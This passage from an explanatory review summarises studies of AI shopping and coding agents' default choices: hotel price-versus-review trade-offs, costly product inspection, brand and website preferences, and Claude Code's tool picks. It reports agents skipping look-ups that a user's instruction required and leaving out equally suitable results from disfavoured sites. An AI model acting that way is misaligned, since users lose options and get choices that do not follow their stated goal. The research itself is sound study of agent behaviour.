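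Models from the same provider were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different providers. The average correlation was 0.08 within providers and 0.09 across them.

### Comparison with human travellers

Kireyev used published estimates for human travellers to calculate the value of one extra review point, on a ten-point scale, for a $250 room. Studies of how hotel prices change with reviews imply a value between $2 and $22. Studies of actual bookings imply between $0 and about $30 when the rating rises on one platform, or $61 when ratings rise on several platforms together. The lowest value for any AI model, $68, is above all of these estimates.

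The comparison is rough because hotel prices depend on how many rooms are available as well as on what guests want. Real travellers also spend their own money and have to search for information that the models received on a card. Nobody has given the PriceBench tasks to people.

The equation may also overstate what the models would pay, because it has no constant for each hotel. In ACES, a constant for each product absorbed the effects of its brand and picture. A hotel's guest score hardly changes between appearances, so the review weight comes mostly from comparing different hotels. If hotels with high scores also have appealing names or locations, the review weight will include some of that appeal. Similarly, if expensive hotels are attractive in ways the equation omits, the models will seem less sensitive to price than they are.

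Reusens and colleagues made a closer comparison by reusing the room attributes and prices from an earlier study of human guests. They gave three models 240 pairs of rooms costing between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The table shows willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars (US$1 is about HK$7.8).

| Attribute | Human guests | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 771 | 511 | 116 | 264 |
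| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 |
| Refundable booking | 122 | 1,616 | 712 | 439 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 325 | 304 | 165 |

The models would pay more than people for club access and a refundable booking but less for a harbour view, so they don't value every kind of quality more than people do. The individual figures are also unstable. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms, the value of the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 for Llama and rose from HK$116 to HK$365 for GPT-4o.

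Club access may have scored highly because its description was the longest. The description mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails, and removing those details roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to positive framing, but some of the drop is reasonable, since a club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one that may not.

### Changing the prompt

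To test how much his results depended on the prompt, Kireyev gave six models four alternative versions. One presented the hotels as JSON, a structured data format, and another listed price first. A third added a persona by telling the model to book for a value-conscious client. The fourth asked for chain of thought, or written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the willingness to pay for one review point at $250. The original figures differ slightly from those above because Kireyev recalculated them on a subset of the tasks.

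| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Persona | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

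The persona raised willingness to pay in all six models, though the increases for Qwen3 4B and Phi-4 Mini were small compared with their margins of error. It described the client as "value-conscious", which can mean someone who wants good value and not simply a low price. In the shop experiments, plainer statements that the user was price sensitive or on a tight budget pushed agents towards cheaper products. Kireyev's persona also added a client, which the original prompt didn't have. Testing a prompt that mentions a client without describing them would show which change mattered.

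Chain of thought lowered willingness to pay in all five models tested with it. Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020, the highest of the five, to $147, which was in the middle of the group and close to Claude Haiku 4.5's figure in the main experiment. Kireyev reports that no model's lean between price and quality flipped, meaning that the models still favored better reviews and lower prices wherever he could estimate both weights. That claim covers only the direction of these preferences, so it holds even for a change as large as Phi-4 Mini's.

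The order of the models was more stable than the dollar figures. Its rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, was 1.00 with JSON, 0.94 with price first, 0.89 with the persona and 0.70 with chain of thought. The 0.70 is weak evidence of stability, because a random order of five models would correlate with the original at least that well about 12% of the time. GPT-5.4 was not among the models retested.

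Price weights also changed with the number of hotels. With three hotels per task instead of two, GPT-5.4's price weight shrank from −7.02 to −4.91, while Qwen3 30B-A3B's grew from −0.40 to −2.20. The models' ranking by price sensitivity remained similar, with a correlation of 0.88. Weights estimated from pairs also correctly predicted which of five hotels a model would choose in 42% to 52% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

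Other experiments have found that measured preferences depend on wording. When Reusens and colleagues paraphrased their prompt, Gemini's estimates stayed fairly close together, but some of Llama's became negative. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which had models choose between names, cities and numbers, found that changing the prompt could activate or suppress each preference.

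A figure such as $68 for Gemma2 9B therefore depends on the prompt, card layout and equation as well as the model. Its figure ranged from $37 to $215 across the five prompts. A comparison between models can still hold when the figures change. The dollar value of a review point was lower for Gemma2 9B than for GPT-5.4 Nano with every prompt.

Buecheler and colleagues argue that willingness to pay in the economic sense requires a specified user, a budget and a price that counts as a cost. Kireyev's main prompt specifies no user or budget, and some models count a low price against a hotel. It is safer to read his dollar figures as exchange rates between price and reviews. They describe a model's choices but don't show that the model, or anyone it represents, values a review point at that amount.

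### One level of detail

The main experiment uses only one level of specificity, near the least specific end of the range. It measures what a model does by default, but not how much a user must say to change that default. The persona is the closest thing to a second level of specificity, but it is ambiguous.

Reusens and colleagues found that clearer descriptions of the user had very large effects. For a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro always booked the cheaper room. For a business traveller who wanted a comfortable stay and whose company would pay for everything, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room.

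That second figure mainly shows that Gemini had almost stopped considering price, because dividing by a price weight close to zero gives a very large number. When the prompt also included three past bookings in which the business traveller had chosen the more expensive room, Gemini began to favour higher prices for their own sake, so the calculation no longer made sense.

Both descriptions push the model to an extreme. To find out how strong a default is, a researcher would need to use the same hotels with milder instructions, such as a request to save money where the difference in quality is small.

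## A vague goal when product details cost money to inspect

PriceBench and ACES showed agents every attribute at once and for free. On a real site, an agent may have to open another page to learn what a package weighs, so it decides what to look up before choosing what to buy. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University studied this with Tool-Lab, a simulated shop that hides product details until the agent requests them. In a working paper revised in October 2026, they tested eight language models, varying how clearly the prompt stated the goal and whether each look-up cost money.

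### Facts behind separate calls

*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment in which models chose between coffees. The goal either clearly specified the lowest price per weight or used vaguer wording. Inspecting a detail was either free or cost a simulated $10. Dollars, cents and package weight were separate fields, and an agent had to make a call for each one. Wadi and Ma could therefore see which facts an agent requested as well as which coffee it picked.

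Psychologists have long studied people this way. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) describes Mouselab, a 1988 computer task that hides the payoffs and probabilities of several gambles until the participant clicks on them. The sequence of clicks shows which information the person considered before choosing.

Three imaginary coffees show why each field matters.

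| Coffee | Dollars | Cents | Weight | Price per 100 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 95 | 250 g | $3.98 |
| Q | 12 | 10 | 340 g | $3.56 |
| R | 9 | 20 | 200 g | $4.60 |

An agent that requests only the dollars sees a tie between P and R. If it also requests the cents, it sees that R has the lowest sticker price (the price of the whole package). It must request the weights to learn that Q is the best value and R the worst. An agent that buys R may not care about value for money, or it may never have learned what the bags weigh. The purchase alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the record of calls shows whether the agent requested the weights.

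### Cost matters most when the goal is vague

The table shows how often the models chose the coffee with the lowest unit price, averaged across all eight.

| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% | 60 points |
| Specific | 94% | 83% | 11 points |

The cost did far more damage under the vague goal. The difference between the two drops is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of cost depends on the wording:

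(89 − 29) − (94 − 83) = 60 − 11 = 49 points

Comparing the goals instead gives the same 49-point difference. Vague wording lowered the rate by 5 points when inspection was free and by 54 when it cost $10. A researcher who tested only free inspection would have concluded that agents take a vague request to mean the lowest unit price and that spelling it out hardly helps, which is not true when inspection costs money.

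The interaction is also large when measured in odds, a useful check because differences in percentage points can mislead when some rates are close to 100%. The inspection cost cut the odds of choosing the lowest unit price by a factor of 20 under the vague goal (from about 8 to 1 to about 0.4 to 1) and by a factor of 3 under the specific goal (from about 16 to 1 to about 5 to 1).

The other coffees may also satisfy the vague goal, so the remaining 71% of choices are not necessarily mistakes. Nordqvist mentions differences between models but gives no figures for them, and the average doesn't show them. The average would be 29% if all eight models chose the best unit price 29% of the time, or if two always chose it and the other six chose it about 5% of the time. In the second case, the effect on a shopper would depend almost entirely on which model they used.

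### Saving the inspection fee

Skipping the weight can be sensible. *Paying to Know* (2026), which envisages markets where shopping agents pay small sums for verified product information, gives a standard for when to stop. The agent should estimate what each available fact is worth, buy the most cost-effective one, and stop when the next fact is worth less than its price. In symbols, it should look only if:

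E[value of the best choice after looking] − value of the best choice now > cost of looking

Suppose an agent knows the three sticker prices and is about to buy R, but would buy Q if it knew the weights. Q costs $12.10 for 340 g of coffee, and the same amount at R's unit price would cost $15.64, so knowing the weights saves $3.54. Even if one $10 call revealed all three weights, the shopper would lose $6.46 by paying for it. The agent also can't know in advance that the weights will change its choice, so the expected saving is even smaller. The call would save money only if the shopper wanted at least three bags of Q.

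On this reading, an agent with the specific goal needs the weight because the user has asked for the lowest price per weight. With the vague goal, knowing the weight would only help it save a few dollars. That would explain why the $10 cost left most choices unchanged when the goal was specific. This reading also fits the models' neglect of cents when the goal was vague and inspection cost money, because the cents always change the price of a bag by less than a dollar.

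Some independent evidence suggests that stating a price can improve an agent's decisions about when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that keep searching after judging their evidence useless. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 200 questions with the cost of each call stated in the prompt. At one cost setting, its net score was 0.154 higher than without that information. About 5% of the runs without the stated cost had formatting failures or cut-off answers, which slightly favoured the new prompt, but these seem too few to explain most of the gain.

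Avoiding the $10 inspection charge is frugal if the user pays it, but if a platform pays, the agent saves the platform money and serves the user worse. The charge may also change the agent's beliefs about the user, since an agent with a vague goal could take "$10 per inspection" as a sign that the user wants it to look up as little as possible.

### Settling for the sticker price

Alternatively, the agents may have skipped facts they needed and fallen back on a simple rule, such as buying the coffee with the lowest visible price. They could usually do the arithmetic when details were free, and they were often willing to pay for details when the goal was specific. The 29% therefore can't be due to inability, but it could be due to a habit of taking shortcuts when the user hasn't said which details matter.

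What the models skipped supports this reading. They often left out weight and cents in particular, so they presumably paid to see the dollars more often. That is hard to justify by strictly comparing costs with savings. In the example, the dollars differ by only $3 between coffees, so seeing them is hardly worth $10 either, and an agent buying one bag should perhaps inspect nothing. If it does pay for one kind of fact, the weight can matter as much as the price, because the largest bag holds 70% more than the smallest, while the highest price is only about 32% above the lowest. Paying $10 to see the dollars but not the weight looks more like following a rule that treats price as the important fact.

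The 11-point drop under the specific goal supports the same conclusion. The user had asked for the lowest price per weight, so an agent that didn't request the weight, to save $10, was neglecting the instruction. Some of the drop could have other causes, such as mistakes by agents that did request everything, but the cost seems to have led at least some agents to skip information the task required.

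Splitting a price into dollars and cents is artificial and could have caused the omissions by itself. An agent might have taken the dollar field for the whole price, or given up because a unit price required three kinds of fact instead of the usual two. Wadi and Ma therefore repeated part of the test with price as a single field. The models could still omit the weight when the goal was vague and inspection was costly, so the split cannot be the whole explanation. But the repeat doesn't show which reading is right. A thrifty agent would still save $10 by skipping the weight, and an agent that shops by sticker price would now get all of it in one call and stop there.

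A game with a precise goal gives a better idea of how well models weigh the cost of information. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) adapts a human task in which the player chooses one of several baskets of hidden prizes. The player can reveal the prizes one at a time, but loses points for each one revealed (Dolan, 2026, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*). Losses and rewards are both counted in points, and the goal is to finish with as many as possible, so it is clear what the user wants and who loses the points.

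Many of the 14 models still searched badly. Some chose a basket without revealing anything, while others spent too many points uncovering entire rows or columns. Some looked only at the far left of the grid or along diagonals. Prompting models to reason step by step helped little, though models trained to reason at greater length behaved more like people in some configurations. These results make it harder to assume that an agent in Tool-Lab didn't inspect a product's weight because it had calculated that the information wasn't worth $10.

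The thrifty reading explains the size of the interaction well, but it does not easily explain why agents would pay to see dollar amounts and not weights. An agent might sensibly inspect fewer details when inspection costs money, yet use a crude rule to decide which ones to skip.

Changing the fee or the quantity would separate the readings better than changing the display again. A thrifty agent should start requesting the weight when the fee falls from $10 to 10 cents, or when the user wants 50 bags instead of one. An agent that skips the weight whenever inspection costs anything would still skip it in both cases. A researcher could also add a unit-price field at the same $10 fee. An agent that wants good value and will pay for one kind of fact should choose that field, while an agent that shops by sticker price would keep requesting the sticker price.

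### A choice that begins with what the agent looks up

When product details were free to inspect, the models given the vague goal chose the coffee with the lowest unit price 89% of the time. This suggests that they preferred good value per gram by default, but when details cost money, they often didn't pay to see the weight. A researcher who fitted a logit choice model to only the purchases from the vague, costly condition could miss that preference. If the agents rarely saw the package weight, its estimated effect would be small, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the agents didn't care how much coffee they got for their money.

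The averages give a rough idea of how often this must have happened. Suppose that agents with all the necessary facts chose the lowest unit price as reliably as they did when inspection was free. Then sessions with all those facts can make up at most this share of the vague, costly sessions:

0.29 / 0.89 ≈ 33%

The true share would be lower if agents sometimes found the best coffee by luck. So in at least two-thirds of the sessions, the agent seems to have lacked something it needed before it compared anything.

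A missing fact can ruin a task even when the agent does everything else well. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), removing one required look-up tool from a retail agent cut its success rate from 67% to 24%, while its average number of calls fell from 6.6 to 5.0. The researchers withheld the tool, so the result shows the effect of a missing fact, not a tendency to skip the look-up. But an agent judged by its number of calls would have looked more efficient without the tool, even though it usually failed.

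Having all the facts doesn't guarantee a good choice either. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) gave an AI buyer in a simulated subscription market two contracts that stated every fee. In one case the contracts cost 166.8 and 288, but the buyer left out some of the charges and arrived at 129 and 162. It then chose the second contract, which was worth 60 more than it cost, over the first, which was worth 121.2 more. The calculator that processed its figures made no arithmetic error. The final choice alone would not show whether the buyer had left out charges or had never opened the fee schedule.

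The buyer also did better when it could reason at greater length. Across 12 of Ning's scenarios, it made the best choice 30% of the time with a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) and 87% of the time with a limit of 8,192. An agent can therefore do less reasoning as well as fewer look-ups, and a log of look-ups shows only the second. To find where a default begins, researchers need to record which facts the agent requested and check whether it used them correctly.

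Whoever sets the cost of inspecting products can influence the choice without changing the products. In the basket game, one nudge made some prizes cheaper to reveal. Dolan reports that when the cheap information pointed towards a worse choice, people used it 57% of the time, and most of the models used it between 83% and 100% of the time. Sellers can also profit from making a fact harder to use. Against one fixed rival in Ning's market, a seller's average profit was 17.73 when its contract stated the fees directly and 28.23 when it put the same clauses in a different order, even though the buyer had a calculator. A coffee seller with small bags would have a similar reason to show the price prominently and put the weight on another page.

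## Familiar brands and preferred sources

An agent that hasn't looked up a fact about a product can still guess it from the name of its brand or seller. If a page omits the price, the agent may assume that Walmart is cheap, and if there are no reviews, it may assume that a well-known brand is reliable. So names could matter most when the user or the page gives few details. If an agent buys headphones from a famous brand instead of a similar pair from an unknown one, there are three likely explanations.

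- **Familiarity:** the famous name appears often in the text the model learned from, and the model picks what it has seen most.
- **Reputation:** the model has learned that the brand's products are usually good and infers that this pair is too.
- **Attributes:** the famous pair suits the user better, perhaps because it is lighter, and the agent would choose it without seeing the name.

Users would welcome a choice based on attributes and might accept one based on reputation, but they don't benefit from one based only on familiarity. A record of purchases doesn't show which of these reasons was behind a choice, so GPT-5.4's preference for certain hotel chains is also hard to interpret.

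### Matching results from different websites

Total spending doesn't reliably show which websites agents prefer. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) names Expedia and Booking.com as the two largest merchants in a sample of purchases made through AI agents. But a site can sell a lot because it appears in many searches, ranks near the top of the results or has better offers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) controlled for such advantages and found that half of the models it tested avoided Expedia.

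The researchers gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. Each model searched the live web and saw up to ten results at a time, with a title, a short extract and a web address for each, but couldn't open any pages. It was told to select every result that satisfied the request.

Another language model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, without seeing web addresses or site names. It agreed with human judges on 85% to 89% of requirements, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Song and colleagues then paired results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. They rotated each list so that each result appeared once in every position, and compared the paired results at the same position.

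For example, suppose Walmart and eBay both offer wireless headphones for under $50. If the agent selects the Walmart result when it is third in the list, but not the eBay result when that one is third, Walmart scores 1. The opposite outcome scores −1, and selecting both or neither scores 0. Song and colleagues combined these scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which is a logit choice model with one weight for each site, extended to allow for ties. A site's preference score is:

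τ = (e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1 + ν e^(β/2))

Here β is the site's rating, which is 0 for an average site, and ν sets how common ties are. If β is 0.5 and ν is 2, τ is about 0.12, so the agent should select the site's results 12 percentage points more often than an average site's.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others for products, hotels and papers. Across the four most common sites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and site showed a significant preference. The median score was +15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models also largely agreed, as only 2 of the 12 sites were preferred by at least one model and avoided by another.

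The kind of business doesn't explain these preferences. All 12 models preferred Walmart, by 11 to 25 points, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, a direct competitor of Expedia. Clear preferences were rarer among less common sites. GPT-5.4 Nano significantly preferred five of the 110 shops with enough data and avoided 17.

These requests were fairly specific, and many listed product features and a price limit. In ACES, clear requirements almost eliminated the effect of position because only one product met them. Here, several results could meet the requirements, and the agent was supposed to select all of those results. An agent that leaves out an equally suitable result from Expedia is therefore doing more than breaking a tie, because the user never sees an option that the agent should have shown.

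### Worse items from better-liked sites

Song and colleagues also paired results that met the same requirements, except for one that only one of the results met. When the agent selected only one result from a pair, they counted how often it chose the one that met fewer requirements. The table gives medians across models and domains.

| Site of the worse result | Site of the better result | Worse result selected |
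|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Models' avoidance of some sites led to more mistakes than their preference for others. In every domain, most models picked the worse result more often when it came from a neutral site and the better one from an avoided site than when it came from a preferred site and the better one from a neutral site.

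The 68% can reflect differences between pages as well as the effect of a site's name, because Song and colleagues labelled a site "avoided" if agents tended to pass over its results for any reason. For hotels, the judge counted a page listing several properties as meeting a requirement if any one of them did. A long list could therefore meet as many requirements as a page about a single suitable hotel, and an agent might sensibly prefer the page about the single hotel. To measure the effect of the name, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

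### Hiding and swapping names

In the first of two experiments, Song and colleagues showed agents the same lists with the web addresses and site names hidden, then with both restored. On average, restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9, widening the gap by 11.7 points. Most of the change came from the address alone.

For comparison, the median scores for the most common sites, +15 and −18, are 33 points apart. If the gap was similar for the sites in this experiment, names and addresses accounted for about a third of it. The rest would have come from the text of the results or from clues to the site that the masking missed.

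In the second experiment, agents chose between two results that met the same requirements, one from a preferred site and one from an avoided site. Each result kept its title and text, but half the trials swapped the two sites' labels. Agents also saw the results in both orders, so neither the text nor the position could favour one label.

All 12 models still chose the preferred label more often in all three domains, although a few of the differences for hotels were not significant. Averaged across the models, the preferred label's lead was 39 percentage points for products, 14 for papers and 11 for hotels. For products, the lead ranged from 19 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 65 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 65-point lead means that Maverick chose the product with the preferred label about 82% of the time, assuming it always chose one of the two.

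These effects are larger than those of hiding the names, perhaps because an agent choosing between two similar products has little else to base its choice on. The effects show that names affect choices but not why, since familiarity with a name and trust in it would produce the same result.

### Supplying a missing price

If agents use names to guess missing facts, providing those facts should weaken the names' effect. Song and colleagues noticed that when a result didn't show a price, agents sometimes justified choosing a preferred shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. They therefore added the same acceptable price to both products. In separate tests, they told the agent either that the shop had no relation to the price or that the avoided shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often five models chose the product from the preferred shop.

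| Model | Original | Same price shown | "No relation" | Avoided shop "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Showing the price reduced Tulu's lean towards the preferred shop (how far its choices were from an even split) by about three-quarters, but reduced Qwen's by only about 6%. Qwen's remaining lean may come from assumptions about other things, such as delivery times or return policies. It may also come from a preference for that shop's descriptions, since each product kept its own shop's text in this test.

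Telling the agent that the shop had no relation to the price changed almost nothing, though it should have stopped any guessing about prices. Telling agents in ACES to ignore position was similarly ineffective. Telling the agent that the avoided shop was cheap did change its choices, but this gave it a new reason to choose that shop and didn't remove the old assumption.

### The same story from two outlets

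*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had already isolated the effect of names in a more artificial setting. The study tested 12 models from six providers, mostly small and older ones such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In the direct test, models had to choose the better of two sources. In the indirect test, they had to choose the better of two versions of the same news story, paper or product, each with a different source attached. For news, the standard was journalistic quality.

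They repeated this for every pair of sources and ranked each source by the percentage of comparisons it won. Larger models generally had stronger preferences. Where models had strong preferences, their rankings were strongly correlated. Khan and colleagues suggest this may come from shared training data. The direct and indirect rankings often disagreed, so asking a model which outlet it trusts may not predict which outlet's articles it will choose.

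Outlet names also influenced agents' choices between real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, agents chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and would choose an article with a right-leaning perspective if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce this preference and sometimes strengthened it.

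Amazon sellers are a useful contrast because few of their names are well known. When models chose among sellers of the same product, they put more weight on ratings and price, and instructions easily changed their choices. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to prioritise price. Telling a model what to look for seems to work better than telling it what to disregard.

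### Fame and good reasons

Some of the preferences that Khan and colleagues found make sense. When a paper was about medicine, models chose the version attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, compared with 19% when it was about computer vision. The retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Each name was equally familiar in both cases, so familiarity alone can't explain the drop, and the models seem to take into account what each source is good at.

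Models sometimes preferred a less relevant source, ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics. They also sometimes failed to recognise a source. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its handle on the social network X, @apfactcheck. Because this kind of preference depends on the name the model sees, an impostor with a similar name could benefit from it.

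Khan and colleagues also replaced names with credentials. Models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, which is at least a relevant signal because it measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. But some models preferred news outlets with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. The models also judged an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the number of years or the founding date. Both carry the same information, so no reasonable view of older outlets could explain the difference.

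Khan and colleagues looked for a simple effect of exposure by counting how often outlets' names appeared alongside "journalistic standards" in ten collections of training text. The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News ranked low despite high counts, while CNN and the BBC ranked high despite low counts. This is weak evidence against familiarity as the explanation, since the count covers only one phrase and doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. Better evidence comes from two models built on the same Llama base, which share their initial training text but have markedly different preferences because their later training differed.

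Song and colleagues showed how later training can have this effect. They invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. One shop had the better product in 80%, 50% or 20% of the 5,000 training examples, depending on the version of the training data. The models then chose between equally suitable products, one from each shop. Models trained on the 80% version chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. Those trained on the 50% version split their choices evenly, and those trained on the 20% version chose it 25% to 29% of the time.

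Both shops appeared equally often in every version, so a better track record was enough to create a preference without any extra exposure. The experiment doesn't test whether exposure alone would also be enough. The models kept relying on the shop's name when neither product was better, which shows that they can keep applying a sensible lesson after it stops being useful.

Balanced training, in which Amazon had the better product half the time, also removed an existing preference for Amazon. Before this training, the same models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54% to 63% of the time, even though the products were equally suitable. Afterwards, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time.

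### A detail that overturns the default

A short description of the user's needs can reverse an agent's preference between brands. In *Welcome to the B2A Economy*, Moore and Moore (2026) report tests of four consumer agents (Grok Bot, Muse, Instinct and Dots) with 1,270 prompts and 11,307 completed runs. The agents' picks overlapped considerably when requests were broad.

The tests come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Moore and Moore write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their article advises businesses on how to get agents to choose them. Their partner, The Prompting Company, sells help with this. Y Combinator's *The Prompting Company* describes its work as helping products "get discovered & used by AI agents". The company's named customers include Nvidia and Google but none of the four brands in the table below. Preqin's *The Prompting Company*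 does not name Andreessen Horowitz among the investors in the company's October 2025 funding round.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Shark FlexStyle or Dyson Airwrap hairdryer | Shark in 91% of runs |
| The same, for fine or colour-treated hair | Dyson in 51% |
| The same, for daily use | Dyson in 88% |
| Graphic design software | Canva in 78%, Adobe in none |
| The same, for professional-level output | Adobe in every run |

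Moore and Moore don't give the number of runs behind each percentage or the full wording of the prompts. The 51% could easily be an even split. But Dyson can have won at most 9% of the runs without added detail, so an even split would still be a large change.

None of these details clearly rules out the original choice, since someone with fine hair can use either dryer. The acceptable options stayed much the same, but the agents compared them differently. The default could also disadvantage users who say little. Someone who dries their hair every day but doesn't mention it would usually get the Shark, although the same agents would usually pick the Dyson if they knew.

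Familiarity can't explain the reversal, because both brands were just as well known after the user mentioned daily use. Moore and Moore attribute it to the product features the agents considered. Without further detail, the agents concluded from reviews that the cheaper Shark performed about as well, but when the user added needs, they focused on weight, maximum temperature and noise. However, the agents could see the brand names throughout, and Adobe's reputation as the professional's choice would produce the same result as comparing features.

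Familiarity could still influence which products an agent considers at all, but so can the catalogue it searches. Muse, the only one of the four agents that fully shows its research, usually starts with Meta's own product catalogue and retrieves at most 50 options. When it also browses the web, it looks at three product pages on average. A brand missing from the catalogue can therefore be excluded before the agent compares any products. The agents also check their memory of the user first, so measuring their default preferences requires an account with no history.

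Tests of sellers in the same project fit the reputation explanation better. EconoTimes reports that in 275 comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more trusted, more expensive one, the agents recommended the trusted seller 72% of the time. Discounts below 10% didn't change their choice, and they avoided the cheaper seller when the discount exceeded 50%. They may have taken a very low price as a warning, unlike the agents that bought fake Christmas deals. When two sellers charged the same, the agents chose the one with the better return policy, which a buyer can check, in 86% of tests.

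Four changes to the hairdryer task would help separate the explanations. The table shows what should happen if only one explanation were true.

| Change | Familiarity | Reputation | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a new need | Same choice | Choice may change | Choice may change |
| Remove both names | Preference disappears | Preference disappears | Same choice |
| Swap the names | Choice follows the name | Choice follows the name | Choice follows the features |
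| Add a missing fact, identical for both | Same choice | Preference weakens | Same choice |

Moore and Moore made only the first change, which counts against familiarity as an explanation but can't separate the brand's reputation from the product's attributes. Swapping the brand names would separate them, but these products are so famous that an agent may notice when a page describes an Airwrap under Shark's name. Researchers could avoid this problem by describing two dryers that neither company sells and putting each brand's name on each description equally often.

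## Coding agents asked for a tool without one being named

A coding agent, which reads and changes the files of a software project, often has no list of options to choose from, unlike a shopping agent choosing among the products on a page. If a developer tells it to "add caching", it can install one of many existing tools or write the feature itself, but it has to think of these options before it can compare them.

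In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave 2,430 open-ended requests to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recorded what it picked. They published the study through Amplifying, a company that sells this kind of measurement to the makers of developer tools. One of its products measures how often agents choose a client's tool and what they choose instead, and another tests whether changes to a client's documentation help agents complete tasks. The company also offers reports to investors, and in *AI agents are reshaping market share. Who's winning?* it tells them that shifts in agents' picks show up "quarters before they hit reported revenue". Amplifying therefore gains if clients believe that agents' defaults decide sales, although it publishes the study's data and lists many of the study's limits.

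### 2,430 requests and 2,073 picks

The prompts covered 20 categories of tool, from databases to payments, with five phrasings for each. Ong and Vikati used four new projects: a web application built with the JavaScript framework Next.js, a data service in Python, a web page with no server of its own, and a command-line program. Not every category suited every project, which left 270 combinations of project and prompt. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) answered each one three times, giving 2,430 responses. No prompt named a tool, and every project was reset to its original state after each prompt.

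A separate Claude Code agent then read each response and extracted the main recommendation, finding one in 2,073 responses (85.3%). In more than half of the other 357, Claude Code stopped to check with the user, either asking a clarifying question (136) or asking for permission to proceed (68). In the rest, it named no tool (71), wrote little or nothing (61) or misunderstood the request (21).

The share of responses with no pick varies by category. It was 41% for feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off. The table shows how much the choice of denominator affects the results.

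| Category | Most common pick | Share of picks | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions | 94% | 84% |
| Payments | Stripe | 91% | 71% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui | 90% | 71% |
| Feature flags | Custom code | 69% | 41% |
| User login | Custom code | 48% | 39% |
| Caching | Redis | 42% | 36% |
| Background jobs | BullMQ | 25% | 16% |

Custom code was the most common label overall, with 252 picks (12%). The count favors custom code because an agent can write its own code in almost any category, whereas GitHub Actions is an option in only one. Ong and Vikati read 50 of the responses labelled as custom code and found that about 80% built the feature from scratch.

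The extraction made other mistakes. A manual check of 50 picks found that about 85% were correct. In one published example, the user asked for a database and Claude Code recommended "PostgreSQL with Drizzle ORM". The extractor recorded Drizzle, a library that programs use to communicate with a database, instead of PostgreSQL, the database itself.

### What the wording gives away

In the average category, 76% of the phrasings led to the same top tool. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since identical prompts produced the same pick in all three runs only 73% of the time. But the phrasings were also different kinds of request. "Add user authentication" is an instruction to do the work, while "i need a database, what should i use" is a request for advice.

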